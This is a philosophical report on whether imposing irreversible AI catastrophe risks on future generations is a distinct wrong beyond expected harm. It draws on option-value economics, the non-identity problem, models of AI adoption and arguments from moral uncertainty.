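# Irreversibility as a distinct wrong in risking AI catastrophe for future people

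## The question and the terms it needs

In the ethics of risk, a harm is irreversible when nobody can later undo it or make up for it without unbearable sacrifice. The idea has a long history in medicine, public health and environmental protection. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that it appears explicitly in some statements of the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should guard against grave damage before they have full proof of it. Irreversibility matters for artificial intelligence because some of the worst outcomes people fear would be permanent. Humanity could die out, lose control of its own affairs to machines, or fall under a regime that nobody could remove. A company or government that takes such a risk imposes it mostly on people who do not exist yet, who have no say in the decision and could not reverse the outcome if it went badly.

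A permanent disaster is usually worse than a temporary one because it lasts longer and hurts more people. But suppose two risks carry the same expected harm, and later people could correct the damage from only one of them. The question here is whether it is worse to impose the other. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, raised much the same question about losses in general, asking whether a loss is especially bad if people cannot reverse it in due course. Irreversibility has extra weight if some moral reason against an irreversible risk remains after we fully count its expected harm. If it has no extra weight, permanence matters only because it makes harms larger or more likely.

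### Expected harm and existential catastrophe

The expected harm of an act is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives has an expected harm of 100 lives, the same as the certain loss of 100. The probabilities are those that a reasonable observer would assign on the evidence available at the time. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gives the example of an empty cave that is still unsafe, in the sense that matters for a decision, to someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

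Bostrom also gives the most cited definition of an existential risk, as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Besides extinction, this covers a civilization that collapses and never recovers, one that reaches its technological peak in a hopelessly flawed form, and one that does well for a time and then permanently ruins its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it already destroys all potential, and the discussion around the definition makes clear that Ord means permanent destruction.

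So permanence is part of the concept, but it does not follow that permanence matters morally in itself. Bostrom's case for taking these risks seriously rests almost entirely on how much would be lost. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone would wipe out all the rest of human history. Both arguments concern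 the size of the loss, which is a separate question from whether a loss is worse because it is irreversible.

Greaves describes an imaginary case that separates the size of a loss from its permanence. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, more than would otherwise live from the year 2200 onwards, and all of them live in torment. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, yet it is over within two centuries. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, which seems right. The disasters that people worry about are both huge and lasting, so it is hard to tell which feature they are reacting to.

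### What "irreversible" means

Writers often use "irreversibility" without defining it. A literature review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found no explicit definition in 74.7% of the articles that used the terms substantively. Some authors mean a final end, while others mean only that a change will outlast the period they care about.

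Read strictly, "irreversible" could apply to every loss or to none. Sunstein points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, and some critics build an objection on this. Greaves observes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom, so in another sense no loss is irreversible. A usable definition therefore has to mention cost and time. In this report, a harm is irreversible if it is impossible, or possible only at prohibitive cost, for anyone later to undo it or make up for it on a timescale that matters to those affected. A forest that would take 20,000 years to grow back is irreversibly lost to the people who live beside it. On this definition irreversibility comes in degrees, and some cases will be borderline.

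Discussions of permanent harm tend to run together four different things.

A harm can last a long time without being irreversible. A bad law can stand for three hundred years even though any parliament in that time could quickly have repealed it.

Another is the impossibility of correction, meaning that later people cannot stop or change what earlier people set in motion. They then have to live with someone else's mistake, even if they recognize it as one.

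Redress means remedy or compensation for those who suffered the wrong, and it can happen with or without correction. If a tyranny falls after eighty years, the wrong has been corrected, but its first victims are dead and no court can do anything for them. A company that permanently floods a valley might compensate the farmers in full, giving them redress even though the flooding is never reversed.

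Last, a harm may destroy something unique. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, discusses a row of poplars near Oxford whose felling the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned as a permanent loss. People have replanted the row twice since, and poplars stand there today. A walker who wants shade and a fine view has lost nothing, but the trees Hopkins knew are gone, and Westeren leaves open whether some value went with them. Uniqueness does not determine how much a loss matters, either. Spiekermann remarks that filling in a local pond might be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, but troubles people far less. Any account of irreversible loss therefore needs some view of what is worth keeping.

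These distinctions limit what any one argument can prove. If permanent harm has extra weight because it destroys unique things, then a permanent harm that destroys nothing unique, such as a lasting fall in income, doesn't have that extra weight. If the extra weight comes from victims going without redress, then a fund that paid them would remove it, even though the harm continued.

### Two gambles with equal expected harm

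We can test the question by imagining a government that has to choose between two policies with the same benefits. Each policy has a 1% chance of causing harm, which we can measure in arbitrary units.

| | Correctable gamble | Permanent gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per year, if it occurs | 100 units | 5 units |
| Duration | 50 years | 1,000 years |
| Can later people end it? | Yes, and after 50 years they do | No |
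| Total harm, if it occurs | 5,000 units | 5,000 units |
| Expected harm | 50 units | 50 units |

If only expected harm counts, the two gambles are equally bad, so anyone who thinks the permanent one is worse has to say what makes it worse other than the amount of harm.

The expected harm of the correctable gamble already fully reflects later people's ability to correct it. If they couldn't, and the harm continued at 100 units a year for the same thousand years, the total would be 100,000 units and the expected harm 1,000. Their ability to act reduces the expected harm to 50. Anyone who gives irreversibility extra weight therefore has to show that later people's inability to act makes the permanent gamble worse in some further way that expected harm doesn't include.

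The comparison also needs some assumptions about how to add up harm. Two come from Bostrom's simplified framework, in which value is additive and does not depend on when it occurs. The timing assumption matters a great deal. If future harm were discounted by just 1% a year, the expected harm of the correctable gamble would fall to about 39 units and that of the permanent gamble to about 5, so the permanent gamble would look far better. The units should also cover everything bad about the harm except its permanence. If intense suffering is worse than the same amount spread thinly, the units already allow for this. The permanent harm lasts a thousand years rather than forever so that the totals can match, but that is still some forty generations, long enough to be effectively permanent for anyone living through it.

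Real permanent harms are usually also larger than correctable ones. A harm of 5 units a year that never ended would exceed the correctable gamble's total in year 1,001 and keep growing. Most people's horror at extinction or endless tyranny is therefore weak evidence that irreversibility carries extra weight, since the amount of harm might explain all of that horror. Intuitions about the matched pair are better evidence, but still somewhat suspect, because it is hard to picture a thousand years of harm that nobody can stop without picturing more harm than the example specifies.

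The pair also leaves out learning. Real decision-makers do not know in advance how bad a policy will prove, and keeping a choice open until they know more can be valuable. Economists call this option value, and there is a separate dispute about whether expected harm already includes it.

### The non-identity problem

Most victims of the permanent gamble would be people not yet conceived when the government made its choice. This raises a well-known puzzle about whether anyone can wrong such people.

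Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, sets it out with a case called the Risky Policy. A community chooses between two energy policies, both safe for at least two centuries, and picks the risky one, which gives a somewhat higher standard of living over that time. Two centuries later, a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. But the choice of policy also changed daily life, and with it who married whom and when they conceived their children. A child conceived at another time would have been a different child. (Parfit suggests that a British miners' strike in 1974 altered the timing of thousands of conceptions merely by making television close down an hour early.) After two hundred years, plausibly nobody is alive who would have existed under the safe policy. So although it looks obvious that the community wronged the victims by making them worse off, it did not make them worse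 off if their lives are worth living on the whole, because without the risky policy they would never have lived.

Parfit contrasts this with a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, causing a similar catastrophe two centuries later. The same people would have existed whether or not the technician did the job, so the failure is plainly worse for those it harms. The puzzle therefore arises because large policies affect who exists, not because the harm is distant in time. A decision about how to develop AI would be a large policy in this sense.

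The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several replies. A few philosophers accept the conclusion, including David Boonin, who holds that such choices are not wrong so long as the resulting lives are worth living. Most find this very hard to believe, since it would excuse almost any recklessness towards the distant future.

A more common reply is the impersonal view that what matters is how well people fare, whoever they turn out to be. Parfit leans toward this view. He denies that wrongs require victims and is inclined to think that the objection to the Risky Policy is as strong as the objection to the technician. But the simplest impersonal theory, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, ranks a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Pluralists try to soften this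 conclusion by giving weight both to total wellbeing and to what happens to particular people, but they have yet to say precisely how to balance the two.

Others argue that an act can wrong or harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* develops one version, the threshold conception of harm, on which an act can harm people by causing them to live below a minimum they have a claim to, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This test alone is too narrow, because a thief who steals a rich man's car harms him but leaves him far above any minimum. The entry therefore also keeps the ordinary comparison with how well off the victim would have been, for cases where the victim would have existed either way. Other replies question the assumptions about personal identity or the reasoning about probabilities,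 or place the wrong in the motives of the person who acts.

The verdict on the two gambles depends on which reply we accept. Many victims of the correctable gamble are already alive when the government decides, whereas nearly everyone harmed by the permanent gamble would owe their existence to it. If Boonin is right, nobody has a complaint about most of the permanent gamble's 5,000 units, and it is the *less* objectionable of the two. The impersonal reply makes the gambles equal again, but without treating anyone as wronged. Anyone who wants to say that permanence wrongs later people needs something like the threshold view. Claims to redress need something like it too. If only those whom an injustice made worse off can claim compensation, then the descendants of enslaved people have no claim for slavery itself, because without it they would not exist. Many theorists resist that result.

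### AI outcomes that could be permanent

Even a very large AI disaster would not necessarily be irreversible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate severe but recoverable disasters from permanent endpoints and insist that evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A civilization-scale catastrophe may still be recoverable if people survive, keep or rebuild enough of what a civilization needs, and can still direct their own affairs.

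Extinction is the clearest case of a permanent catastrophe. It leaves nobody to correct the mistake or receive redress. It also prevents later people from existing, so it is not obvious who could have a complaint about it apart from those it kills.

Humanity could permanently lose control even if everyone stayed alive. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of getting it back. Delegation that people can still revoke therefore does not count. Disempowerment could happen without any dramatic event. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, in some material comfort, until they could no longer take them back.

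The remaining candidate, entrenched rule by a few, is the least clear-cut. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, although only the inner circle knows this and the resistance still has hope. In another of her cases, the regime has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and she still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe. Such a takeover is an example of lock-in, an event after which some feature of the future is very unlikely to change. Whether a regime could be that durable is disputed. Its rule also may not be strictly irreversible, because the rulers might be able to end it at any time. But their subjects cannot make them do so, and for them the harm may be little different from one that nobody can end.

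## The view that expected harm already counts irreversibility

On one view, irreversibility matters only because it changes an act's consequences. A harm that nobody can end usually lasts longer, so the total harm is greater. People who make a commitment they can't undo also lose the chance to act on anything they learn afterwards. A full calculation of expected harm includes both effects, so permanence adds nothing further.

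A careless calculation of expected harm can easily leave out the lost chance to learn. Economists identified this mistake in the 1970s and corrected it without adding any penalty for permanence. Their correction is probably the best support for the view.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should develop a tract of wild land now or decide later. Development is permanent. The future benefits of developing and preserving the land are uncertain today, but the government will know them before it makes the later decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. If the government develops now, the land is developed in both periods, whatever the government learns. If it waits, it can use the new information to choose between development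 and preservation.

The mistake is to replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages before comparing them. Suppose development would be worth 60 in the later period, while preservation would be worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so an analyst who works with averages plans to develop and values the land at 60. But a government that waits will develop if preservation proves worthless and preserve if it proves worth 100. It gets 60 or 100 with equal probability, an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value of leaving the land alone in the first period.

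If D and P are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, then

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

This is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning can always do at least as well, on average, as someone who chooses before. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, nevertheless used the averages.

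None of this depends on a dislike of risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) later took a similar approach to the precautionary principle, using ordinary expected utility theory and Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence.

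Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) applies the idea to a firm that can commit to a project now or wait for more information. The firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that it will soon regret committing, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect this comparison. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that if the project turns out well, the firm collects the same later profits whether it entered early or waited. The two policies can therefore differ only in what happens in the meantime or if things go badly.

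Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory of investment on similar reasoning in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an opportunity to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option and gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so it should require more than a positive expected return.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls the resulting willingness to spend more on precautions an "irreversibility premium". On this conception, the premium is a payment for flexibility, not an extra moral charge on permanent harms, and someone who pays it expects to do better overall. Sunstein also describes a separate conception, which concerns goods that differ in kind from anything that might replace them. Option value doesn't settle whether irreversibility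 in this second sense has moral weight of its own.

### A decision about deploying AI

Suppose a developer has built an AI system that has a 90% chance of being safe. If the developer deploys it, society gains 100 if it is safe and loses 500 if it is not. Nobody can withdraw the system once it is out. The developer can also wait, at a loss of 10, and learn for certain whether the system is safe before deciding.

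| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 0.9 × 100 − 10 | 80 |
| Deploy now, with a bad deployment reversible at a total loss of 50 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 40 − 10 | 30 |

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so a developer who compares it only with doing nothing will go ahead. But waiting is worth twice as much. If somebody could notice a bad deployment and undo it at a loss of 50, deploying now would be worth 85 and waiting 80. Irreversibility changes the decision, even though every number in the table is an ordinary expected value with no added penalty for permanence.

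Waiting has this advantage only when three conditions hold. The act must be irreversible, or at least hard to reverse. It must be possible to delay it. If the developer had to deploy now or never, the choice would be between 40 and 0, and deploying would be right. Useful information must also arrive during the delay. If nothing will be learned, waiting just reduces 40 to 30. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives much the same account, describing how to adapt the usual decision rule to uncertainty and irreversibility when there is an opportunity to learn. Bernanke's model likewise implies that uncertainty does not affect the timing of an investment if the uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon.

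Real tests are imperfect. Suppose that waiting detects an unsafe system with probability d, and that a safe system always passes. The developer deploys whatever passes, so the chance of deploying an unsafe system falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 − d). The value of waiting is then

90 − 50 × (1 − d) − 10 = 30 + 50d.

This exceeds 40 only if d is greater than 0.2. A test that catches one unsafe system in ten isn't worth the delay in this example, however permanent the harm. So someone who wants to pause for safety reasons has to say what people could learn during the pause and how likely they are to learn it.

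The two economic traditions measure slightly different things. Fisher treats their models as formally equivalent, while Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning once the choice has been kept open from the net value of keeping it open. With a perfect test, learning is worth 50, because it raises the value of waiting from 30 to 80. The net advantage of waiting over deploying is only 40, because delay reduces the value by 10.

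Under Bernanke's rule, the developer should also wait, because delay loses 10, while the chance of a regretted commitment times the size of the loss is 0.1 × 500, or 50. Waiting is still better by 40 if the gain from a safe system rises to 1,000, since deploying now would be worth 850 and waiting 890. However, this assumes that the loss from delay stays fixed at 10. If waiting instead lost a tenth of the gain, deploying now would be better, at 850 to 810. People who cite the bad news result against fast deployment therefore need to check whether delay would reduce the benefits of AI.

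Besides bad news about engineering, people might learn that they had been wrong about what was worth having. Westeren notes that losses of value may become apparent only after it is too late to prevent them. Option value can in principle cover this kind of discovery too, although the probabilities are much harder to assign.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour doing less, either. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a chance of irreversibility can lower or raise the best initial investment in a policy, depending on which direction of change is impossible. If the developer in the example could choose any scale of deployment, instead of all or nothing, the case for starting small would usually hold but could fail. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for starting small holds more widely than economists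 had recognised, except when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. One would expect such exceptions if irreversibility mattered through its consequences, since consequences depend on circumstances.

### The charge that expected value neglects irreversibility

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses the same economics to reach the opposite conclusion. Li argues that some tasks done on computers will still need human judgment, partly because mistakes in them are irreversible. Li cites Arrow and Fisher and claims that standard expected-value optimisation will "systematically underweight" the value of flexibility, because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation. Li also describes an "architectural contradiction" between maximising expected utility and acting well when actions cannot be undone.

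Li is right about one-shot calculations. A system that compares deploying with not deploying, and cannot represent waiting or later choices, will pick 40 over 0 and never consider 80. But Arrow and Fisher were maximising expected benefits over both periods. The 80 is also an expected value, and anyone maximising expected value would choose it if waiting were an option. Bernanke derived the demanding standard for irreversible commitments by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later choices to find the plan with the highest expected return. Li has identified a fault in how some people and systems set up the problem, but that fault is no reason to think a correct calculation must miss something about permanence.

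Li also says that optimisation is the wrong approach when the cost of error is "unbounded and unrecoverable". An unbounded loss can be a problem for expected harm. A harm that went on forever at a constant rate, with no discounting, would add up to infinity, and multiplying infinity by a small probability still gives infinity. Expected harm could then no longer rank a 1% risk as better than a 2% risk. But this problem comes from infinite totals, and a permanent harm can have a finite total, as the permanent gamble does.

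People who calculate expected harm might routinely overlook the choices they will have later, or guess badly at what they will learn, and these errors might mostly favour acting too soon. If so, they could make better decisions by following a rule of treating irreversible acts with extra suspicion. A defender of the expected-harm view can accept such a rule as a correction for human error without giving permanence extra weight, because the reason for following it would still be to reduce expected harm.

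### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have used this framework to ask how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming but becomes more optimistic with each year without one.

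In their main case, where damage exceeds the value of what the technology produces, a sector should adopt it only if

current gain > (chance of disaster per year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from being stuck).

Irreversibility enters this condition as a probability. If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the expected loss.

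Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the risk starts at about 1% a year. Half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot go back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, adoption should be slow at first and speed up later, taking about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year. After 40 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 3%.

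If the technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. More capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the far future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this is higher in sectors where getting stuck with the technology is more likely.

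All these results assume that people learn at the same speed however much AI they use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people may recognise many misuses before a technology spreads. But they acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, presents a two-period model in which people can discover harm from AI only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", where the information arrives without any adoption.

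Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 100 in each period, and there is a 26% chance that AI is harmful and also does damage of 400 in each period. Ignoring discounting, full adoption for one period is worth 100 − 0.26 × 400, or −4. But one period of full use will reveal whether AI is harmful, and if adoption is reversible, society can then stop using harmful AI. The second period is then worth 0.74 × 100, or 74, and the two periods together are worth 70. So even someone who expects a loss in the first period should adopt AI at full scale to learn whether it is harmful.

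If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth −8 over the two periods, because society would have to live with harmful AI even after discovering the harm. Half-scale adoption is still worth about 13.5, because it gives society a 50% chance of spotting harmful AI while only half the economy has committed to it. So even when adoption is irreversible, a pessimist may do better with a limited trial than by staying out.

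Gans compares first-period adoption in each case with what a planner would do if learning were impossible. "Optimistic" here means the planner would adopt AI on present evidence.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

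The two papers therefore disagree mostly about how people learn about harms, which probably varies from one harm to another. A laboratory test might show that a model gives dangerous chemical advice, but nobody may discover what a new kind of social media does to a society until millions of people use it. Gans also points out that governments can make adoption easier to reverse. They could, for instance, pay for research on several AI designs, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful.

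Neither model fits extinction or permanent disempowerment well, because both assume a planner who survives the bad news and can still change whatever remains reversible. Learning by doing is useful only if people survive the first clear sign of trouble and remain free to act on it. If the first sign is the catastrophe itself, people learn nothing they can use from wide deployment, and years without a disaster may be only weak evidence of safety. This is a reason to put different numbers into the calculation, particularly for the chance of detecting danger in time, but it doesn't show that permanence has extra weight.

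### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk offers a simpler rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people concerned with humanity as a whole. They should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom again bases the rule on how much such a catastrophe would destroy, not on any extra weight for irreversibility, even though the rule singles out permanent disasters.

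The rule follows from maximising expected value if every acceptable outcome is worth about the same amount, V, and every catastrophe is worth about zero. The expected value of a policy is then about V times the probability of an acceptable outcome, so maximising that probability also maximises expected value.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi dispute that assumption in a recent paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argue that the value of the future need not be all or nothing, and that people may be able to improve it greatly in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a mediocre future worth 50, and another gives an 85% chance of a much better future worth 80, with catastrophe worth zero in both cases. Someone following Bostrom's rule would choose the first, although its expected value is 45 and the other's is 68. This seems a serious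 problem for the rule as a general guide, but a defender of expected value can accept the criticism because it concerns a shortcut for estimating expected value.

The deployment example shows when Bostrom's rule is a safe shortcut for expected value. If we treat the loss of 500 as an existential catastrophe, and never deploying as acceptable, the rule tells the developer never to deploy unless a test is perfect. Expected value favours deploying now, even over waiting to run a weak test. With a loss of 500,000, the two standards nearly agree, because expected value then favours deploying after a test only if the test catches more than 99.84% of unsafe systems. The rule works when the catastrophe is far larger than every other stake, and in those cases its permanence matters by making it so large.

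### The verdict on the two gambles

On the expected-harm view, the correctable gamble and the permanent gamble are equally bad because each has an expected harm of 50 units. If the permanent harm were 4.9 units a year instead of 5, the permanent gamble would be the better choice.

A chance to learn before choosing doesn't distinguish the two gambles. Suppose the government could pay for a study that showed in advance whether a policy would cause harm. For either gamble, the study would let it avoid a 1% chance of losing 5,000 units by giving up the same benefits, so the study would be worth the same for both.

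Defenders of the view can also argue that if correctability has value beyond its effects, it must sometimes be right to choose a correctable gamble with an expected harm of 51 over a permanent one with an expected harm of 50. Choosing it means accepting more expected harm for the sake of something that, by hypothesis, neither reduces suffering nor saves lives. Opponents have to explain what that something is and why it is worth the additional harm.

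Defenders can make expected harm cover everything by counting the inability to correct a mistake, or going without redress, as a further harm in itself, but then they concede the point in dispute. Opponents need a reason against taking the permanent gamble even when the expected harms are equal and the calculation already includes every later choice and chance to learn. That reason might lie in what people owe to those who come after them, or in the kind of thing they destroy, and it has to hold even for someone who has calculated the expected harm correctly.

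## Moral uncertainty and moral progress as reasons to keep correction possible

The government choosing between the two gambles did not know whether harm would occur, but it knew what would count as harm. Real governments can be wrong about that too. Philosophers call uncertainty about which moral views are correct "moral uncertainty". It may be a reason to avoid permanent outcomes, and a calculation based only on our present values would miss that reason.

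Past societies were confident of moral views that we now find abominable. We probably hold similarly mistaken views, without knowing which they are. Later people may discover our errors, but they couldn't correct them if the outcome were permanent.

### Past moral error

Immanuel Kant was one of the earliest advocates of universal democracy and international cooperation, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had greater moral worth than others (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*). William MacAskill makes a similar point about Aristotle in an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without slavery. Both men were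 intelligent and careful, so our own intelligence and care do not protect us much from serious moral mistakes.

Moral errors are also hard to notice. An engineer who miscalculates a load finds out when the bridge collapses. MacAskill points out to Wiblin and Harris that people who act on a false moral view get no such feedback, and can discover the mistake only by thinking about morality. A society with terrible values could therefore seem normal to the people who run it.

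MacAskill doubts that we have improved enough for the historical record to no longer apply to us. In a 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagines ancient Romans developing an extremely powerful technology while they kept slaves and went to the Colosseum to watch people die. We would not want them to fix their values for all time. He thinks our values are better than the Romans' but still very far from the best, so even well-meaning people today could do great damage by making their own values permanent.

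### Abolition

Slavery is MacAskill's main historical case. British activists founded a society to abolish the slave trade in 1787, Britain banned the trade in 1807, and slavery is now illegal everywhere. Abolition is some evidence that later people find and correct grave errors, but MacAskill argues that it depended on events that could have gone otherwise. He suggests the chance that a society with our level of technology would have banned slavery might be only "50/50". The Netherlands was arguably the first modern economy, but petitions against slavery there attracted almost no signatures. He thinks that if the Industrial Revolution had begun there, the world might now have quite different moral views.

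MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who agrees that abolition was not inevitable. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue because it divided the British elite and gave each side a reason to blame the other. He also says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. It is less clear how unlikely he thinks abolition was, since he declines in that interview to call it unlikely or highly contingent, but told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth. He also warns that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. MacAskill's 50/50 is probably best read as an admission that we don't know.

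If abolition was largely luck, that suggests many of our other values are products of luck too, and so may well be wrong. This strengthens the case for keeping correction possible. But it also suggests that later people could easily fail to correct those values, which weakens the case. We can't safely rely on future people to fix mistakes if they do so only when a revolution happens to split the right elite.

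Brown's history also shows that people can recognise a moral error without correcting it. Nearly every moral tradition, he says, has described slavery as in some way against nature, and enslaved people resisted it throughout history. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. In the 1780s some of them organised, and later they had the support of the world's strongest navy. To correct our mistakes, our successors will have to act on what they learn, and they will need the power to do so.

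### What later people might learn

Spiekermann's version of this argument for caution would hold even if our own values suited us perfectly. We don't know what conceptions of a good life distant generations will choose. An irreversible loss removes some of their options, and those might have been worth more to them than the ones that remain.

Westeren separates three kinds of news that could make later people regret a loss. One of his examples is an unusual cliff formation that rising seas will destroy unless someone pays to protect it. Local people don't mind looking at it and children enjoy playing on it, but nobody would pay much to keep it. After it has gone, people might learn any of these things:

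- The cliff would have been useful. It contained a rare mineral, for instance, that a new technology requires. Nobody's values have changed.
- People have come to want something that only the cliff could have given them, because it would have suited their tastes exceptionally well.
- The cliff was valuable all along, and the people who let it go were mistaken.

Only the third kind of news reveals a moral error, or at least an error about value. Westeren argues that economists usually allow for the first kind, often neglect the second, and leave out the third because they treat value as the satisfaction of preferences. Readers who don't believe in objective value can reject the third and still accept the others.

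One objection is that people adapt, so if the cliff disappears, later generations will enjoy something else and never miss it. Westeren replies that people under repressive regimes often go on valuing forbidden ways of life, even when doing so harms them greatly. This shows that adaptation has limits, but those people usually know what they have lost, while someone born long after a way of life has vanished may not. Westeren's better argument is that if perfect adaptation made every loss harmless, we would have no reason to mind leaving our descendants a world stripped of nearly everything we value, and hardly anyone believes that.

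He recommends preserving things that differ widely from one another, since we can't predict what people will value. He does not think we should save everything that someone might one day want, because the money could often save something else. The last steppe is worth more effort than one of many, though it is worth less if a similar landscape will survive.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed applying this caution to civilisation as a whole. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would put off its largest irreversible choices until it had worked out what is of value. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary that makes this the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level, then reflects for what Ord describes as "centuries (or more)", and only then begins to fulfil its potential, perhaps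 by settling other star systems.

MacAskill has suggested that ten billion people might spend 10,000 years on the project, and in another interview he mentions a million years. He defends such figures by comparing them with how long humanity could last. If it lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its lifetime as seven hours is of an eighty-year life, and many people spend longer than seven hours choosing a career.

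MacAskill says little about how to organise the period, except that people should commit themselves to as little as possible. They would pursue things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge of the world, more empathy and better cooperation, without adopting one method of moral inquiry in advance. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements themselves, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless simply to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

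### When keeping values open is better

Suppose a government could permanently fix its society's present values, and it thinks the probability that they are right is 0.6. Fixing them is worth 100 if they are right and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is 60. If the government keeps them open, the expected value is 100 × q, where q is the probability that its successors find the right values and follow them. Keeping them open is better only if q is greater than 0.6.

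So humility about our own values is not enough to justify openness. If the government's credence were only 0.3, it should still fix its values if q were 0.2. Stressing how terrible it would be to make the wrong values permanent doesn't help either. Suppose wrong values are worth −100 instead of nothing, whether we fix them or our successors arrive at them. Fixing our values is then worth 20 and openness is worth 200q − 100, so openness is better only if q is greater than 0.6, as before.

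It is also easy to overestimate q, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that our successors find the right values, an 80% chance that they act on them if they do, and an 80% chance that nobody has taken away their power to act by then. Each chance is fairly high, but together they make q about 0.58, which is low enough that the government should fix its values now.

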